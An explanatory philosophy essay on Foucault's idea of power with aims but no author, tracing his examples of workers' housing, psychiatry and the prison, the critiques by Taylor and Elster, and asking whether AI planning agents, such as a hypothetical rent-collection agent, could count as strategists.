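# Foucault's power without a strategist, and AI agents that plan

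## What Foucault meant by power that has aims but no author

Michel Foucault (1926–1984) was a French historian and philosopher who was elected to a chair at the Collège de France in 1969 and held it until his death. Most of his books are histories of subjects such as psychiatry, medicine, prisons and sexuality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault* (2003), he asks in them which seemingly necessary features of human life could have been different. In 1976 he argued that relations of power are "intentional and nonsubjective", meaning that they show clear aims even though no person or group devised the whole.

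Readers could already challenge Foucault's view that power has aims but no author by pointing to a king, a ruling class or a state with a plan. AI agents, computer systems that plan steps towards a goal and carry them out, are a newer possible counterexample. Foucault's thesis combines several claims, and whether these agents weaken it depends on what those claims are.

### Power with a king

Foucault opposed the familiar view that power is a thing somebody holds. In this view, a sovereign exercises power through law, commanding and forbidding, and everyone else obeys or is punished. Foucault called this model "juridico-discursive". Scott, in *Foucault's Analysis of Power's Methodologies*, describes power in this model as running downwards from a legitimate authority and working mainly by restraining people. To understand such power, one asks who holds it and what the holder intends.

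In *The History of Sexuality*, Foucault argued that European monarchies grew up as systems of law, and that people learned from them to think of power in legal terms. *Power/Knowledge* (Foucault, 1980), a collection of lectures and interviews from the 1970s, adds that the revival of Roman law in the twelfth century helped the monarchy build its administrative and finally absolute power. The crown's opponents then adopted the same legal language. Eighteenth-century critics complained that the French king kept overstepping the law. More radical critics in the nineteenth century argued that law was itself a way of doing violence on behalf of the few. Foucault objected that both groups still assumed that power ought to take the form of law.

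This is why Foucault remarked that in political thought "we still have not cut off the head of the king". Scott thinks the image understates the argument, because cutting off a head removes only a figurehead, and someone else can take the empty place. Scott reads Foucault's earlier book *The Order of Things* as having already shown one sovereign authority succeeding another while the structure of sovereignty stayed the same. Similarly, Foucault says that the old picture survives in political thought even where theorists replace the individual sovereign with a collective one. Replacing the king with the people or the bourgeoisie therefore doesn't help if the analyst still asks what the new sovereign wants.

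Foucault had a historical reason for thinking this picture of power out of date. Sovereign power, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his account, took a share of people's wealth, time and strength, and in the end their lives. From the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries onwards, other methods developed alongside it that train people, measure them against a norm and correct them. *Discipline and Punish*, his 1975 history of the prison, traces these methods through prisons, factories, hospitals and schools. People developed the techniques for different and often harmless purposes, and the techniques converged without any central agency deciding to spread them.

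The state and the law are still real in this account, but Foucault calls them "terminal forms", meaning that power relations settle into them and an analyst should not start from them. He credits Machiavelli with seeing the Prince's power in terms of relations of force, and proposes to go a step further and analyze power without the Prince.

### The passage of 1976

The thesis is one of five propositions about power in a chapter called "Method". Just before them, Foucault defines power as the many relations of force at work in a society, along with the ways they support, isolate or reverse one another. He calls all these relations together the network of power.

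Foucault calls power relations "intentional" because an observer can make sense of them through the calculation that runs throughout them. Nobody exercises power "without a series of aims and objectives". He contrasts this with the idea that power relations make sense because something outside them explains them. A likely example is the general Marxist view, discussed in his lectures of January 1976, that political power has its reason for existing in the economy. For Foucault, the aims are in the power relations themselves. A teacher who arranges the desks so as to see every pupil has an aim, and a historian can identify it without first examining the interests of factory owners.

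Aims suggest somebody who has them, but Foucault also calls power "nonsubjective", meaning that it does not result "from the choice or decision of an individual subject". The rest of his paragraph narrows this claim, which looks false on its own, since employers and magistrates make decisions that affect people.

Foucault tells the reader not to look for "the headquarters that presides over its rationality", and he names three groups that one might expect to find there: the caste that governs, the groups that control the state apparatus, and those who make the most important economic decisions. He says none of them directs "the entire network of power". Because he says "entire", he can accept that ministers govern and bankers lend, some to great effect, while denying that any of them runs the whole network.

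Foucault accepts that people act deliberately at the local level. Their tactics are often quite explicit, which he calls "the local cynicism of power". In *Michel Foucault*, an early and influential study, Dreyfus and Rabinow (1982) argue that since people more or less know what they are doing and can often say so, Foucault can take their statements fairly literally. He doesn't need to look for secret motives or treat political actors as hypocrites or pawns.

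The tactics then attract and propagate one another, and they "end by forming comprehensive systems". Their "base of support" lies elsewhere, which presumably means that each tactic depends on conditions its author did not create. Foucault's example, given a year later, is the way French employers of the nineteenth century housed and moralised their workers. He calls these systems strategies, meaning the coherent overall patterns that many linked tactics come to form, rather than plans that somebody works out in advance. The logic of a strategy is clear and an observer can decipher its aims, but Foucault adds that it is "often the case that no one is there" who invented them. He also describes the tactics as loquacious and the strategies as almost unspoken.

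Foucault's denials differ in strength. He states flatly that nobody directs the entire network, but he says only that "often" nobody invented the aims of a given strategy. The interview in *Power/Knowledge* quotes the same sentence in another translation, where it reads "no one can have conceived" the aims, which is much stronger. A strategy that did have an inventor would be a counterexample to this version, whereas the version with "often" allows for such exceptions.

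A few pages later Foucault denies that any single strategy is "valid for all of society", even for sex alone. He describes four, which took shape from the eighteenth century on: doctors treated women's bodies as saturated with sexuality and prone to nervous illness; parents and teachers took charge of children's sexuality; public measures encouraged or discouraged births; and psychiatrists classed unusual pleasures as pathologies. These strategies form a layer between the single tactic and the whole network, and somebody might in principle author something in that layer without coming close to authoring the whole network.

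Foucault's rule of double conditioning describes how tactics and strategies depend on each other. No local arrangement could go on working unless it entered into an overall strategy, and no strategy could have large effects without the support of small and precise relations. But a strategy is not a larger version of a tactic. The father in a family does not represent the king, and the state is not a father on a bigger scale. Foucault says the family could serve in the great "maneuvers" to control the birth rate because it was unlike other mechanisms of power. He does not say there who used the family, so a sceptic will ask who was manoeuvring. Foucault would have to reply that the appearance of a single will comes afterwards, since he says that a great strategy takes on the appearance of a unified and deliberate policy "in retrospect".

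### Who said "a strategy without a strategist"

The best-known summary of this idea comes from outside the book, in a long conversation with Foucault published in July 1977 by *Ornicar?*, a journal run by members of the psychoanalysis department at Vincennes in Paris. One of the participants, Catherine Millot, read the passage back to him, said that he seemed to be defining "a strategy without a subject", and asked how that was conceivable. Foucault did not object to the description. He answered with the history of workers' housing and concluded that a strategy could be coherent and rational even when one could no longer identify a person who conceived it.

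The phrase "a strategy without a strategist" comes from Dreyfus and Rabinow, who asked in 1982 how anyone can speak of intentions without a subject, or of a strategy without a strategist. They call this both Foucault's insight and his problem. An earlier commentator may have used the same words, but Foucault does not use them in the 1976 passage or in his exchange with Millot, so it is a mistake to quote them as his. He did give Dreyfus and Rabinow a neater version of the idea in conversation, when he told them that people know what they do, and frequently know why they do it, but "what they don't know is what what they do does".

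The two phrases rule out different things. A strategist is someone who holds the aim of an overall strategy and picks tactics to serve it, and the overall pattern depends on those choices. "Subject" is a broader and more loaded word, which in the 1977 conversation covers a social class as well as a person. Foucault was willing to say there that the strategy of moralising the workers was the bourgeoisie's, but not that the bourgeoisie, as a subject "at once real and fictive", had invented it and forced it on the working class. He thought the strategy helped to make the bourgeoisie a ruling class in the first place. The distinction matters for machines because a machine might do a strategist's work without being a subject in any sense that Foucault's interlocutors had in mind.

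In the same conversation, Jacques-Alain Miller observed that strategy appeared to have a subject in the nineteenth century, with its centralised state, yet this was exactly the period for which Foucault denied it one. Foucault more or less agreed. The absolute monarchy had a visible ruler, he said, but its power lay in scattered islands and its administration was rigid and let a great deal slip, so grand strategies could not emerge. They emerged once there were parliaments, publishing, universities and great exhibitions. On this account, better communication and organisation make strategies more coherent without giving them an author. But when Miller asked who, then, was struggling against whom, Foucault said the question was preoccupying him and he was "not too sure what the answer is".

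### What a planning machine does to each claim

An AI agent is an AI system that receives or forms a goal, chooses steps towards it, acts through tools and adjusts to the results. Many current agents are built around a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. The model can only write, so developers connect it to software that can search files, run code, send messages or place orders. The model receives a goal and a list of these tools and writes out a next step. The software performs the step and returns the result, which the model uses to choose another step, until it reaches the goal or somebody stops it. Suppose a housing company tells an agent to reduce late rent payments. The agent might sort the tenants by their payment history, write a different letter to each group, see which letters bring in money and drop the rest. Someone at the company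 chose the goal, but possibly nobody there chose the letters.

Foucault wrote nothing about AI agents that plan, so applying his thesis to them is a reconstruction. Dividing the thesis into four claims is also a reconstruction, because he did not separate them, and readers often still don't. The claims need separating because a machine that plans affects only some of them.

One of Foucault's claims is that local tactics are deliberate. The rent agent seems to fit this claim, since Foucault expected the network to be full of parties with explicit aims. It is less clear whether what the agent does amounts to exercising power. The 1976 text offers little help with that question because, as Sluga points out in *Could you define the sense you give the word 'political'?*, Foucault had no theory of action in the 1970s. *Foucault and the Strategic Model of Power* (2014) dates his definition of power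 as action upon the actions of others, and later of free subjects, to 1978 and after.

Foucault's claim that the overall strategy has no author is about how certain patterns came to exist, and planning agents bear on it directly. A strategy would have an author if an agent held its overall aim and chose tactics across many institutions to serve it, and if the pattern would have fallen apart or developed differently without those choices. Foucault makes a weaker and a stronger denial of such authorship. The weaker one says only that strategies "often" lack an author, so it is compatible with an authored strategy of limited reach. An agent that directed the entire network would contradict the stronger one outright. An agent that planned very well, but only about rent, would not be a counterexample to either.

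Foucault also held that people are themselves partly products of power. He makes this argument more in his January 1976 lectures than in the "Method" chapter. Hobbes, in *Leviathan*, had asked how the wills of many individuals could combine into one sovereign will. Foucault wanted to ask the opposite question, how power makes people into the individuals they are. He said that power already has a part in making certain bodies, gestures and desires count as an individual, so the individual is not a "primitive atom" that power acts on only afterwards. The individual then becomes power's vehicle, passing it on to others.

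The first half of this applies easily to AI agents. Companies build them, train them and set them to work for purposes of their own, so an agent is a product of existing power relations in a plainer sense than any person is. That origin doesn't prevent an agent from being a strategist, just as a general who learned everything he knows at a military academy still commands the army. The lectures address only where individuals come from, which is a separate matter from what depends on a planner's plans. The claim does rule out treating the agent as a will that enters society from outside with aims nobody gave it.

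Foucault's remaining claim is that analysts should not look for a headquarters. In the same lectures he calls the question of who has power, and what that person has in mind, "labyrinthine and unanswerable". He recommends starting from the smallest mechanisms and working upwards. He argues persuasively that a historian who begins from the rule of the bourgeoisie can deduce anything. Such a historian could say that adults repressed children's sexuality because industry needed bodies for work and could not let them waste their energy. If adults had encouraged it instead, the historian could have said that early capitalism wanted as many workers as it could get. Because bourgeois rule could account for either outcome, it explains neither, and the historian has to look at families, doctors and schools.

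This is a reason to distrust lazy answers about who is in charge, but it is not evidence that nobody is. A researcher who follows the advice would not find a headquarters even if one existed, so the results cannot support the claim that strategies lack authors. Foucault could perhaps treat the advice and the claim as one thought when the only candidates were kings and classes. They are easier to separate with AI agents, because an operator can record the goal an agent received and every step it took. That makes the question about intentions look more answerable than it was for the bourgeoisie. The record may be incomplete or misleading about why the agent chose as it did, but it would still be odd to refuse to read it on principle. Foucault himself might not have insisted on refusing, since he introduced his rules for the study of sexuality as "cautionary prescriptions" and said that they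 were not methodological imperatives.

An AI agent that really plans might refute the thesis, or it might be one more local tactician. The agent with the rent letters is plainly a tactician. Its goal came from the company, and its letters work only because of tenancy law, bank accounts, courts and credit records that it did nothing to arrange. A strategist would be an agent, or a group of agents acting on a common plan, that also arranged a good part of these laws, institutions and records.

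## How local tactics join into a strategy nobody devised

When Catherine Millot asked how a strategy could lack a subject, Foucault answered with an example from industrial history. It is only a sketch, told in a few sentences without citing documents, but it shows how he thinks local tactics, such as an employer building a row of houses, develop into what a historian can call a strategy towards the whole working class.

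### Workers' housing at Mulhouse

Around 1825 to 1830, at Mulhouse in Alsace and in northern France, the owners of the first heavy industries needed workers who would stay. Foucault describes the labour force of the time as floating and vagabond. The owners used several tactics, each with a purpose they could have stated. They pressed workers to marry. They built housing estates, the *cités ouvrières*, and collected rent in advance while paying wages only at the end of the month, so a family owed money before it had earned any, which presumably made it hard to leave. There were also savings banks, and grocers and wine merchants who acted for the owners.

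In a conversation with the historian Michelle Perrot, Foucault described the usual plan of workers' houses: one room for cooking and eating, one for the parents and one for the children. Better houses had separate rooms for boys and girls. He thought this plan prescribed a morality for the family. An employer who wanted only a steady workforce was therefore also helping to decide how his tenants lived their private lives.

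A discourse of philanthropy about moralising the working class gradually grew up around these measures. It presumably gave people who owned no factory a reason to support what the factory owners were doing. Societies then took up the local experiments and campaigned for them as general programmes. Women's work and the schooling of children became part of the same problem. Parliament dealt with schooling centrally, while employers' unions and chambers of commerce invented new measures and adapted old ones to the time and place. By this stage the measures had become a strategy, and Foucault told Millot that it was "no longer possible" to identify its author.

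The cautious phrase "no longer" leaves open the possibility that somebody conceived much of the strategy early on. Foucault also says that the societies advocated their programmes "consciously". Their members wanted to moralise the whole working class, a much wider aim than keeping one's own mill hands, so a sceptic could call them strategists. The best reply is that they came late. They took up tactics that employers had already tried, and other bodies went on changing those tactics afterwards, so the overall pattern probably did not depend on what the societies chose. Foucault doesn't show this, though, and to do so he would have to compare towns with and without active societies.

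### Whose objective it was

Millot next asked what part social class played. Foucault said this was the centre of the problem, and no doubt of the obscurities in his own account. He called the strategy the bourgeoisie's while denying that the bourgeoisie had invented it. His lectures of January 1976 explain better how both could be true. The bourgeoisie, he said there, never had any use for the insane. Families, doctors and others close to the insane had their own reasons for shutting them away, and their procedures turned out at some point to be politically useful and even profitable. The state and other large institutions then took over these procedures and maintained them.

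On this account, a ruling group can benefit from a technique, and come to own it, without having designed it. This is plausible and fits Mulhouse fairly well, but it still leaves room for choice at the upper levels of society. Officials who review existing techniques and back the useful ones do part of a strategist's work, even if they invent nothing.

Jacques-Alain Miller suggested that there was no subject behind the strategy but there was "an effect of finalisation", meaning that events turn out as if somebody had arranged them towards an end. Foucault accepted the phrase and added that the effect was relative to an objective. When Miller said that the objective must be imposed, Foucault replied that it "turns out to be imposed". He denied that Guizot's schools legislation, Dupin's books or the employers' unions had imposed the moralisation of the workers. He said it came about because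 it met an urgent need to master the floating labour force.

But the need explains the houses only if particular people felt it and acted on it. The longer version of the story includes these people. When Foucault shortens it to "it met the need", he leaves them out, and it becomes unclear whose need it was.

Alain Grosrichard, another of the interviewers, asked whether the model was Mandeville's *Fable of the Bees*. In that eighteenth-century satire, each bee serves its own greed and vanity, and the hive prospers as a result. Foucault said that he "wouldn't exactly say that" and moved on to another example without giving his reason. One difference is that Mandeville's bees want luxuries and don't aim at the hive's prosperity, whereas the employers of Mulhouse already wanted to control workers, and the result was more of that control on a larger scale. The result is closer to what the individuals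 wanted than it is in the fable, which may be why people suspect a plan.

### Psychiatrists and magistrates

Foucault gave Grosrichard the example of the alliance between psychiatry and criminal justice in the nineteenth century. Courts began to call on psychiatrists, and penal controls spread to people whom doctors regarded as abnormal. Foucault wondered why the doctors would want to involve themselves with crime again so soon. They had only just managed, with difficulty, to separate psychiatry from the old practice of confining all sorts of troublesome people together.

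Foucault argued that a newly independent psychiatry needed a recognised basis for intervening in people's lives. He found it insufficient to say that psychiatry was imperialistic and wanted territory. It could get that basis by becoming a branch of public hygiene, which required a disease to treat and a danger to fight, comparable to an epidemic. Doctors found the danger in rare cases in which a seemingly sane person suddenly committed a monstrous crime. They diagnosed homicidal mania, an illness whose only warning signs were so slight that only a trained observer could notice them. If madness could be this dangerous and this hard to see, only a doctor could protect the public from it.

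The magistrates had a different problem. The penal code still rested on punishment and expiation, but prison was supposed to reform the individual prisoner, so a court had to know what sort of person it was dealing with. It could not learn this from a crime without an intelligible motive, so the magistrates reluctantly let the psychiatrists in. Foucault noticed the same way of thinking in his own day, when someone protested that a man named Patrick Henry could not be executed because "you don't understand him". Foucault asked whether it would have been acceptable to kill him if they had understood him.

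Foucault called these pressures "strategic necessities which are not exactly interests". Gérard Miller objected that Foucault had merely replaced the word "interest" with "problem" for the doctors and "necessity" for the magistrates, and had gained little by it. This is a good objection in the case of the doctors, since wanting recognition for one's profession is an interest in the ordinary sense. It has less force in the case of the magistrates, who gave up some authority to people they did not especially want in court. Their position pushed them to do this, and would have pushed anyone else in the same post under the same code.

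Guy Le Gaufey then suggested that the whole analysis rested on the metaphor of an organism, which persists without anyone having to think or will anything. Foucault replied that he had never used the metaphor and that self-preservation was not the issue. He said that a relation of forces can last only through manoeuvre, and that this is even more true if it is to spread. The psychiatrists had to manoeuvre to get themselves accepted as part of public hygiene. People worked at the alliance at every stage, the doctors to gain recognition and the magistrates to find a way to pass sentence, but neither side had a plan for the system that resulted.

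### The prison that failed

At Mulhouse and in the courts, the people involved got more or less what they wanted. The prison is a harder case because its founders meant it to turn criminals into honest citizens, and it did not. In *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault collects the complaints that critics made between 1820 and 1845, which are much the same as today's. Between 1828 and 1834, about 7,400 of almost 35,000 people convicted of serious crimes in France were repeat offenders.

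One of the reasons appears in a newspaper report about a gilder convicted of theft. After his release, the police made him live in Rouen, where nobody would employ him, and refused to let him look for work elsewhere. The town hall gave him eight days' work in the cemeteries at fourteen sous a day. He ate more than two pounds of bread a day at five sous a pound, which left him less than four sous for lodging and everything else, and he stole again.

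Reformers responded to such failures by calling for a return to the true principles of the prison, and a French commission in 1945 was still repeating the maxims of a century earlier. Foucault instead asks what purpose the failure serves. He argues that the prison turned some of the many people who occasionally broke the law into a small, closed group of habitual criminals, whom he calls delinquents. From the 1780s to 1848, popular lawbreaking had been taking on a political character, as when peasants resisted the new property laws or workers smashed machines and formed illegal associations. Delinquents were less of a threat because the police could keep watch on them, and the poor, who were often their first victims, had little reason to support them.

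Delinquents also had more direct uses. They ran prostitution networks that brought large profits to others, and the police hired them as informers and as thugs against strikers. Foucault's example is Vidocq, a former smuggler, pimp and deserter who was sentenced to forced labour, became an informer and ended up as head of a detective force. Police, prisons and delinquents came to support one another. Police surveillance supplied the prison with offenders, the prison made them into delinquents, and the delinquents helped the police, who regularly sent some of them back to prison.

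The wording of *Discipline and Punish* sometimes suggests that somebody intended the prison to fail. Foucault writes that the prison "does not miss its target", and he supposes that punishment is not meant to eliminate offences. In the 1977 conversation he says more clearly that the delinquent milieu was "an entirely unforeseen effect" of imprisonment, with no ruse behind it. From about the 1830s, people found uses for this milieu and it became part of a new strategy. Foucault calls this the "strategic completion" of the apparatus, his word for a mixed set of institutions, laws, buildings and ideas that responds to some urgent need. This account, in which the failure came before its uses, is much easier to believe than one in which somebody designed the prison to fail.

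But once people discover a use for something, they can begin to pursue it deliberately. In a 1975 interview, Foucault said that prison labour had begun as a way of teaching the virtues of work. From the late 1830s, he thought, its pointlessness became an advantage, because prisoners who had learned nothing could only return to crime after their release. He even wondered whether somebody had orchestrated workers' complaints about cheap prison labour to set the workers against the delinquents. Anyone who did so would have been planning on a much larger scale than a local tactic.

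Colin Gordon, who edited Foucault's collection, adds the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that people often make decisions because they expect effects that then fail to happen, and that these expectations may keep them from seeing the effects that do. This could help to explain why the prison survived without anyone having to protect its real function, since reformers kept thinking about the correction it was supposed to achieve. The idea doesn't fit the prison perfectly, because Hirschman thought that people forget the effects they had expected, while the reformers never forgot that they expected correction.

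There is strong evidence that the prison failed and that some people profited from delinquents, but it is much less certain that this profit kept the prison going. Foucault infers that mainly from how long the prison has lasted, and his critics dispute whether a thing's usefulness can explain its persistence at all. He also mentions that deportation was the only alternative anyone considered. Governments may have kept the prison simply because they could think of nothing else to do with convicts.

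### Who is fighting whom

Foucault eventually answered Jacques-Alain Miller's question about who was struggling against whom, though only as a hypothesis: "It's all against all." The proletariat and the bourgeoisie do not enter the struggle as ready-made sides. Miller took this to mean that there are only temporary coalitions, some more lasting than others, and that individuals are the first and last components. Foucault agreed and added "or even sub-individuals", because there is always something in each of us that fights something else.

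Foucault could hardly have left out the addition, because he held that individuals are partly products of power and so could not treat them as the units from which every struggle starts. "All against all" is harder to reconcile with his examples. At Mulhouse the employers, who owned the houses, were consistently on one side and the workers on the other. To account for this, he needs the point he had granted earlier in the conversation, that power relations are unequal and imply an above and a below.

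Gérard Miller also told Foucault that his account of strategies was "all too neat" in how it arranged everything locally, nationally and over centuries, and wondered whether it should leave some room for disorder. Foucault agreed, and said that judges and psychiatrists had begun working together only after a great deal of mess. But he was looking at history as one looks at a battle, where explaining a victory or a defeat requires asking why something worked and how it held up.

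That is a fair defence of his method, and it also explains why the strategy looks so neat. Anyone who starts with the arrangements that lasted will find that the pieces fit, because most of the pieces that didn't fit have disappeared. Gordon makes a related point in his afterword, that programmes nobody carried out tend to drop out of the official record. A historian who also counted the abandoned housing schemes and forgotten philanthropic societies might find the strategy much less coherent.

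### Support from below and from above

Foucault's rule of double conditioning would mean that an employer in Mulhouse could keep collecting rent in advance only while other conditions held, such as courts enforcing debts and neighbouring employers not offering better terms. The larger strategy depended in turn on such employers, because a law on schooling achieves little among families who move every few months, and housing and debts kept these families in place.

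In the 1977 conversation, Foucault says power can move downwards only if something moves upwards at the same time, and he gives feudal society as an example. A serf and the lord who took rent from him dealt with each other almost face to face. Their relation was fairly independent of anything above it, though it still needed the backing of the feudal hierarchy. The French kings could build up a state only because such local relations already existed to support it, and those relations were not copies of the king's power.

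He also admitted a partial exception. Grosrichard pointed out that he had described the Catholic Church as a centre from which power spread outwards to the smallest details of life. Foucault said he had inwardly blushed, but he stood by the description for the period after the Council of Trent in the mid-sixteenth century. The Church had developed detailed techniques of confession and self-examination for training its own clergy, and it then tried to introduce them into society as a whole, a move that he said "was directed from the top downwards".

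The Church's role matters more than Foucault let on, because a single organisation held a wide aim, chose techniques to serve it and set out to apply them to everybody. Foucault could still say that this effort depended on countless priests and penitents, and that the bishops did not intend its results, including the modern preoccupation with sexuality. Even so, the Church came closer to being a strategist than anyone at Mulhouse did.

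### Why the old monarchy had no grand strategies

The exception is also awkward for Foucault's claim that grand strategies emerged only in the nineteenth century. In the conversation with Perrot, Foucault said that the absolute monarchy could not pick out individuals, let alone adjust what it did to each of them, and compared it to a photograph with poor resolution. It dealt with established groups or occasionally made an example of somebody, as its methods of taxation and punishment show. The economic changes of the eighteenth century then made it necessary to reach people's bodies and daily actions through finer channels.

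The nineteenth-century institutions Foucault credited with the change, such as parliaments and publishing, probably played a different role by spreading tactics that would otherwise have stayed local. He doesn't say exactly what each contributed. Presumably, an employer in the north could read about what employers were doing at Mulhouse, and a deputy could turn a local experiment into a law.

The dates are rough, since Foucault himself had traced the four strategies concerning sexuality back to the eighteenth century, and the Church had its channels long before that. His claim is better read as one about the conditions under which local tactics join into a strategy. People must be able to observe the effects of what they do in some detail, news of a tactic must travel, and there must be institutions able to adapt it. The mechanism is therefore not universal, and it could work faster or differently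 if the conditions changed.

The same conditions, such as better communication, would also help a strategist, if there were one. Someone who wanted to direct the moral life of the French working class could have done far more in 1850 than in 1700. Foucault says only that the bourgeoisie's power could develop its grand strategies without our having to assume a subject behind them. He does not argue that better communication makes a subject impossible, and his examples would not support that claim.

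### The mechanism step by step

Foucault never listed the steps of this process, so the list below is a reconstruction from his three examples. Some fit it less closely than others; the prison, for instance, began as a national project rather than a local one. A strategist would have the aim from step 1 and choose the tactics in between to serve it, whereas without a strategist an observer can find the aim only at step 7.

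1. People face a problem in their own place or profession, such as workers who leave or a crime without a motive.
2. They adopt tactics with explicit aims, using the laws, buildings, money and knowledge already available to them.
3. The tactics have effects, and some of these are effects that nobody wanted or foresaw.
4. Other people copy the tactics or find a use for the effects, for reasons of their own. A common way of talking, such as philanthropy or public hygiene, makes the separate measures look like parts of one task.
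5. Organisations with a wider reach spread the measures and adjust them to circumstances.
6. The measures come to depend on one another, and those who gain from them have a reason to keep them going.
7. An observer can now make out a coherent aim in the whole, although no party's choices determined it. The parties have changed along the way, as when factory owners became part of a ruling class and psychiatrists became experts for the courts.

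## Whether a strategy without an author explains anything

A historian who sees a single aim in housing estates, savings banks and school laws may be like someone who sees a hunter in Orion. The hunter doesn't explain why the stars are where they are. The philosopher Charles Taylor asked how an overall aim that nobody has can be connected with what people do on purpose. The social theorist Jon Elster asked, of social science in general, why anyone should believe that an institution exists because somebody gains from it. Foucault's examples are a better reply to Taylor than to Elster.

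### Taylor on purposes that belong to nobody

In *Foucault on Freedom and Truth* (1984), Taylor called Foucault's histories highly original and credited them with uncovering a modern system of power that is strong partly because it looks like science, fulfilment or even liberation. But he objected, among other things, to what he called purposefulness without purpose, a pattern in history that looks like the pursuit of an aim although nobody is pursuing it.

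Patton (1989) notes in *Taylor and Foucault on Power and Freedom* that Taylor agreed with Foucault that people can exercise power without consciously intending to. Taylor did not insist that somebody must have planned the whole. But history consists largely of things people do on purpose, and when these actions also form a pattern that nobody intended, he wanted the historian to show how the actions produced it. For example, if a mill owner builds a row of houses to keep his workers, and the same houses help to change the morals of a class, the historian has to explain how the two are connected as well as report them.

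Taylor thought there were several ways to make the connection. People may have a motive they don't admit to themselves, as when a judge believes he is serving justice but enjoys seeing people punished. Many separate actions may add up to a result nobody intended, as in Adam Smith's invisible hand, where traders who seek their own profit end up serving the public. People acting together may also produce a result they didn't intend. Taylor's example was the Leninist party, which set out to liberate the masses but organised them in a way that destroyed their chances of governing themselves.

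One way to make the connection would have been to trace the strategies back to the interests of a ruling class. Foucault refused to do this, and in Taylor's view he offered no alternative. Taylor compared the result to Schopenhauer's will, a blind striving that underlies the world and belongs to no person.

Taylor was right that Foucault, who took people's accounts of their own tactics fairly literally, made no use of unconscious motives. Sympathetic readers sometimes obscure this point. An essay on Foucault in The New York Review of Books describes power as small local battles whose players "don't know what they are doing". The mill owners knew that they were trying to keep their workers, but not what their combined efforts would produce. If they hadn't known even what they were trying to do, Taylor's question would be much harder to answer.

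The charge is much weaker for unintended consequences, because Foucault's best examples include many of them, such as the delinquent milieu that grew out of the prisons. Kusch (1991), in *Foucault's Strata and Fields*, discusses Foucault's networks of power together with invisible hands. Foucault was reluctant about the comparison with Mandeville's bees, but his account of Mulhouse explains in much the same way as Smith's account of the market.

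Foucault's examples also include collective action by philanthropic societies and employers' unions. His Catholic Church is much like Taylor's Leninist party, since the bishops wanted to save souls but helped produce the modern preoccupation with sexuality.

So Taylor's verdict is too harsh on the examples, but it fits the general statement of 1976 much better. There Foucault writes that tactics attract one another, and he mentions no people. A reader who had only this passage would have good reason to ask who brought the tactics together. The interview in which Foucault includes the people had been available in English since 1980, but he never rewrote the general statement to match it.

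Taylor's list may also leave out a connection. Tiisala argues in *Power and Freedom in the Space of Reasons* (2024) that when people use concepts, they follow rules that shape what they can think and do, and that they don't know these rules because the rules are mostly implicit. A magistrate in 1840 could want to know what sort of person he was sentencing only if he already had the idea that a criminal is a sort of person. Rules like this could explain why people who never met came up with measures that fit together. But they explain what people could think of better than they explain why one measure lasted and another died out.

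Taylor's demand has the same limit. Suppose a historian shows exactly how a prison meant to reform thieves produced more thieves. Taylor should be satisfied, since the pattern has an intelligible connection with what people were trying to do, but we still don't know why the prison survived for another century and a half.

### Why gaining from something doesn't explain it

In *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault says that the prison survived because it carried out certain precise functions. This looks like a functional explanation, which explains why something exists or persists by the effects it has. AcaWiki's *Functional Explanation* names the principle behind many such explanations after the sociologist Robert Merton. According to this principle, if a social practice has beneficial consequences that nobody intended or recognised, those consequences can explain the practice.

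Elster thought this principle was a mistake. Umbrella sellers benefit from rain, but their benefit doesn't explain why it rains. He accepted functional explanation in biology, where natural selection explains how a trait's benefits can make it more common. Dark moths on dark bark are more likely to escape birds, so they leave more offspring, which are also dark. Elster saw no general equivalent of natural selection in society, and in *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982) he criticised Marxists for writing as though there were one.

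He didn't say that a functional explanation of a social practice was impossible in principle. On his account it has to meet five conditions:

1. The practice really does have the effect in question.
2. The effect benefits some group.
3. The people who carry on the practice do not intend the effect.
4. The group that benefits does not recognise the effect, or at least does not recognise that the practice causes it.
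5. The effect keeps the practice going through a causal feedback loop that passes through the group that benefits.

Writers usually skip the fifth condition, which requires a chain of events leading from the benefit back to the practice, like the chain from a moth's escape to its offspring.

Foucault's prison is a good test case for the conditions. The practice is imprisonment, the effect is a small, closed group of habitual criminals, and the beneficiaries are the police and others who could use such criminals.

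Foucault makes a reasonable case for the effect. The case of the gilder at Rouen shows how the police restrictions that followed a sentence could drive a man back to theft. The number of repeat offenders doesn't prove the effect, since some of them would have offended again without going to prison. The police who hired informers did benefit. It is less clear that the propertied classes in general did, since they presumably suffered some of the burglaries. The judges and reformers seem not to have wanted the effect, and Foucault says plainly that nobody foresaw it.

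The case fails Elster's fourth condition, because the beneficiaries recognised the effect. The police who hired Vidocq knew what they were getting, and critics had been complaining in public since 1820 that prisons produced criminals. This is a limited problem for Foucault. If people notice a useful effect and exploit it deliberately, a historian can explain what they do by their reasons, without a functional explanation. Much of what Foucault says about the uses of delinquency is explanation of this kind.

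But it does not explain why the prison lasted. We need the feedback loop for that, and Foucault's circle of police, prison and delinquents looks like one. The circle shows how the cells stayed full, but not why parliament kept voting money for them. Foucault would have to find, for example, police chiefs who defended the prison because it supplied them with informers, and ministers who listened to them.

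A cycle like this can also continue when nobody gains from it. A released prisoner who cannot find work steals, goes back to prison and comes out even less able to find work. Institutions also change people by classifying them. Patton connects Foucault with the philosopher Ian Hacking's idea of "making up people", on which new categories create new kinds of person. Once the law, the police and employers all treat a man as a delinquent, there are fewer other things he can be. This helps explain why there were always more delinquents, but it would explain it equally well if the delinquents had been useful to nobody.

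A defender of Foucault could reply that Elster asks for too much. Doctors knew that some treatments worked long before they knew how, and a historian might likewise know that an institution lasts because it is useful without tracing the feedback loop. This is fair, but the doctors could compare patients. The historian would need to compare places where the police relied on informers with places where they didn't, and see whether the second group was quicker to look for alternatives to prison. Foucault makes no such comparison. The historian would also need to rule out simpler explanations. A prison keeps a burglar off the streets while he is in it, and many people want to see him punished whether or not it improves him.

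### Brenner's charge of functionalism

The sociologist Neil Brenner (1994), in *Foucault's new functionalism*, argued that these problems extended beyond the chapter on the prison. He took the term "new functionalism" from the philosopher Gilles Deleuze and thought it described how Foucault understood power in general. On Brenner's reading, a system of power consists of targets and tactics. The target of discipline, for example, is the individual body, which it is supposed to make obedient and useful. Timetables, rankings and the partitioning of rooms are tactics that serve this target in schools, barracks and factories. When enough tactics serve the same targets, they form a system.

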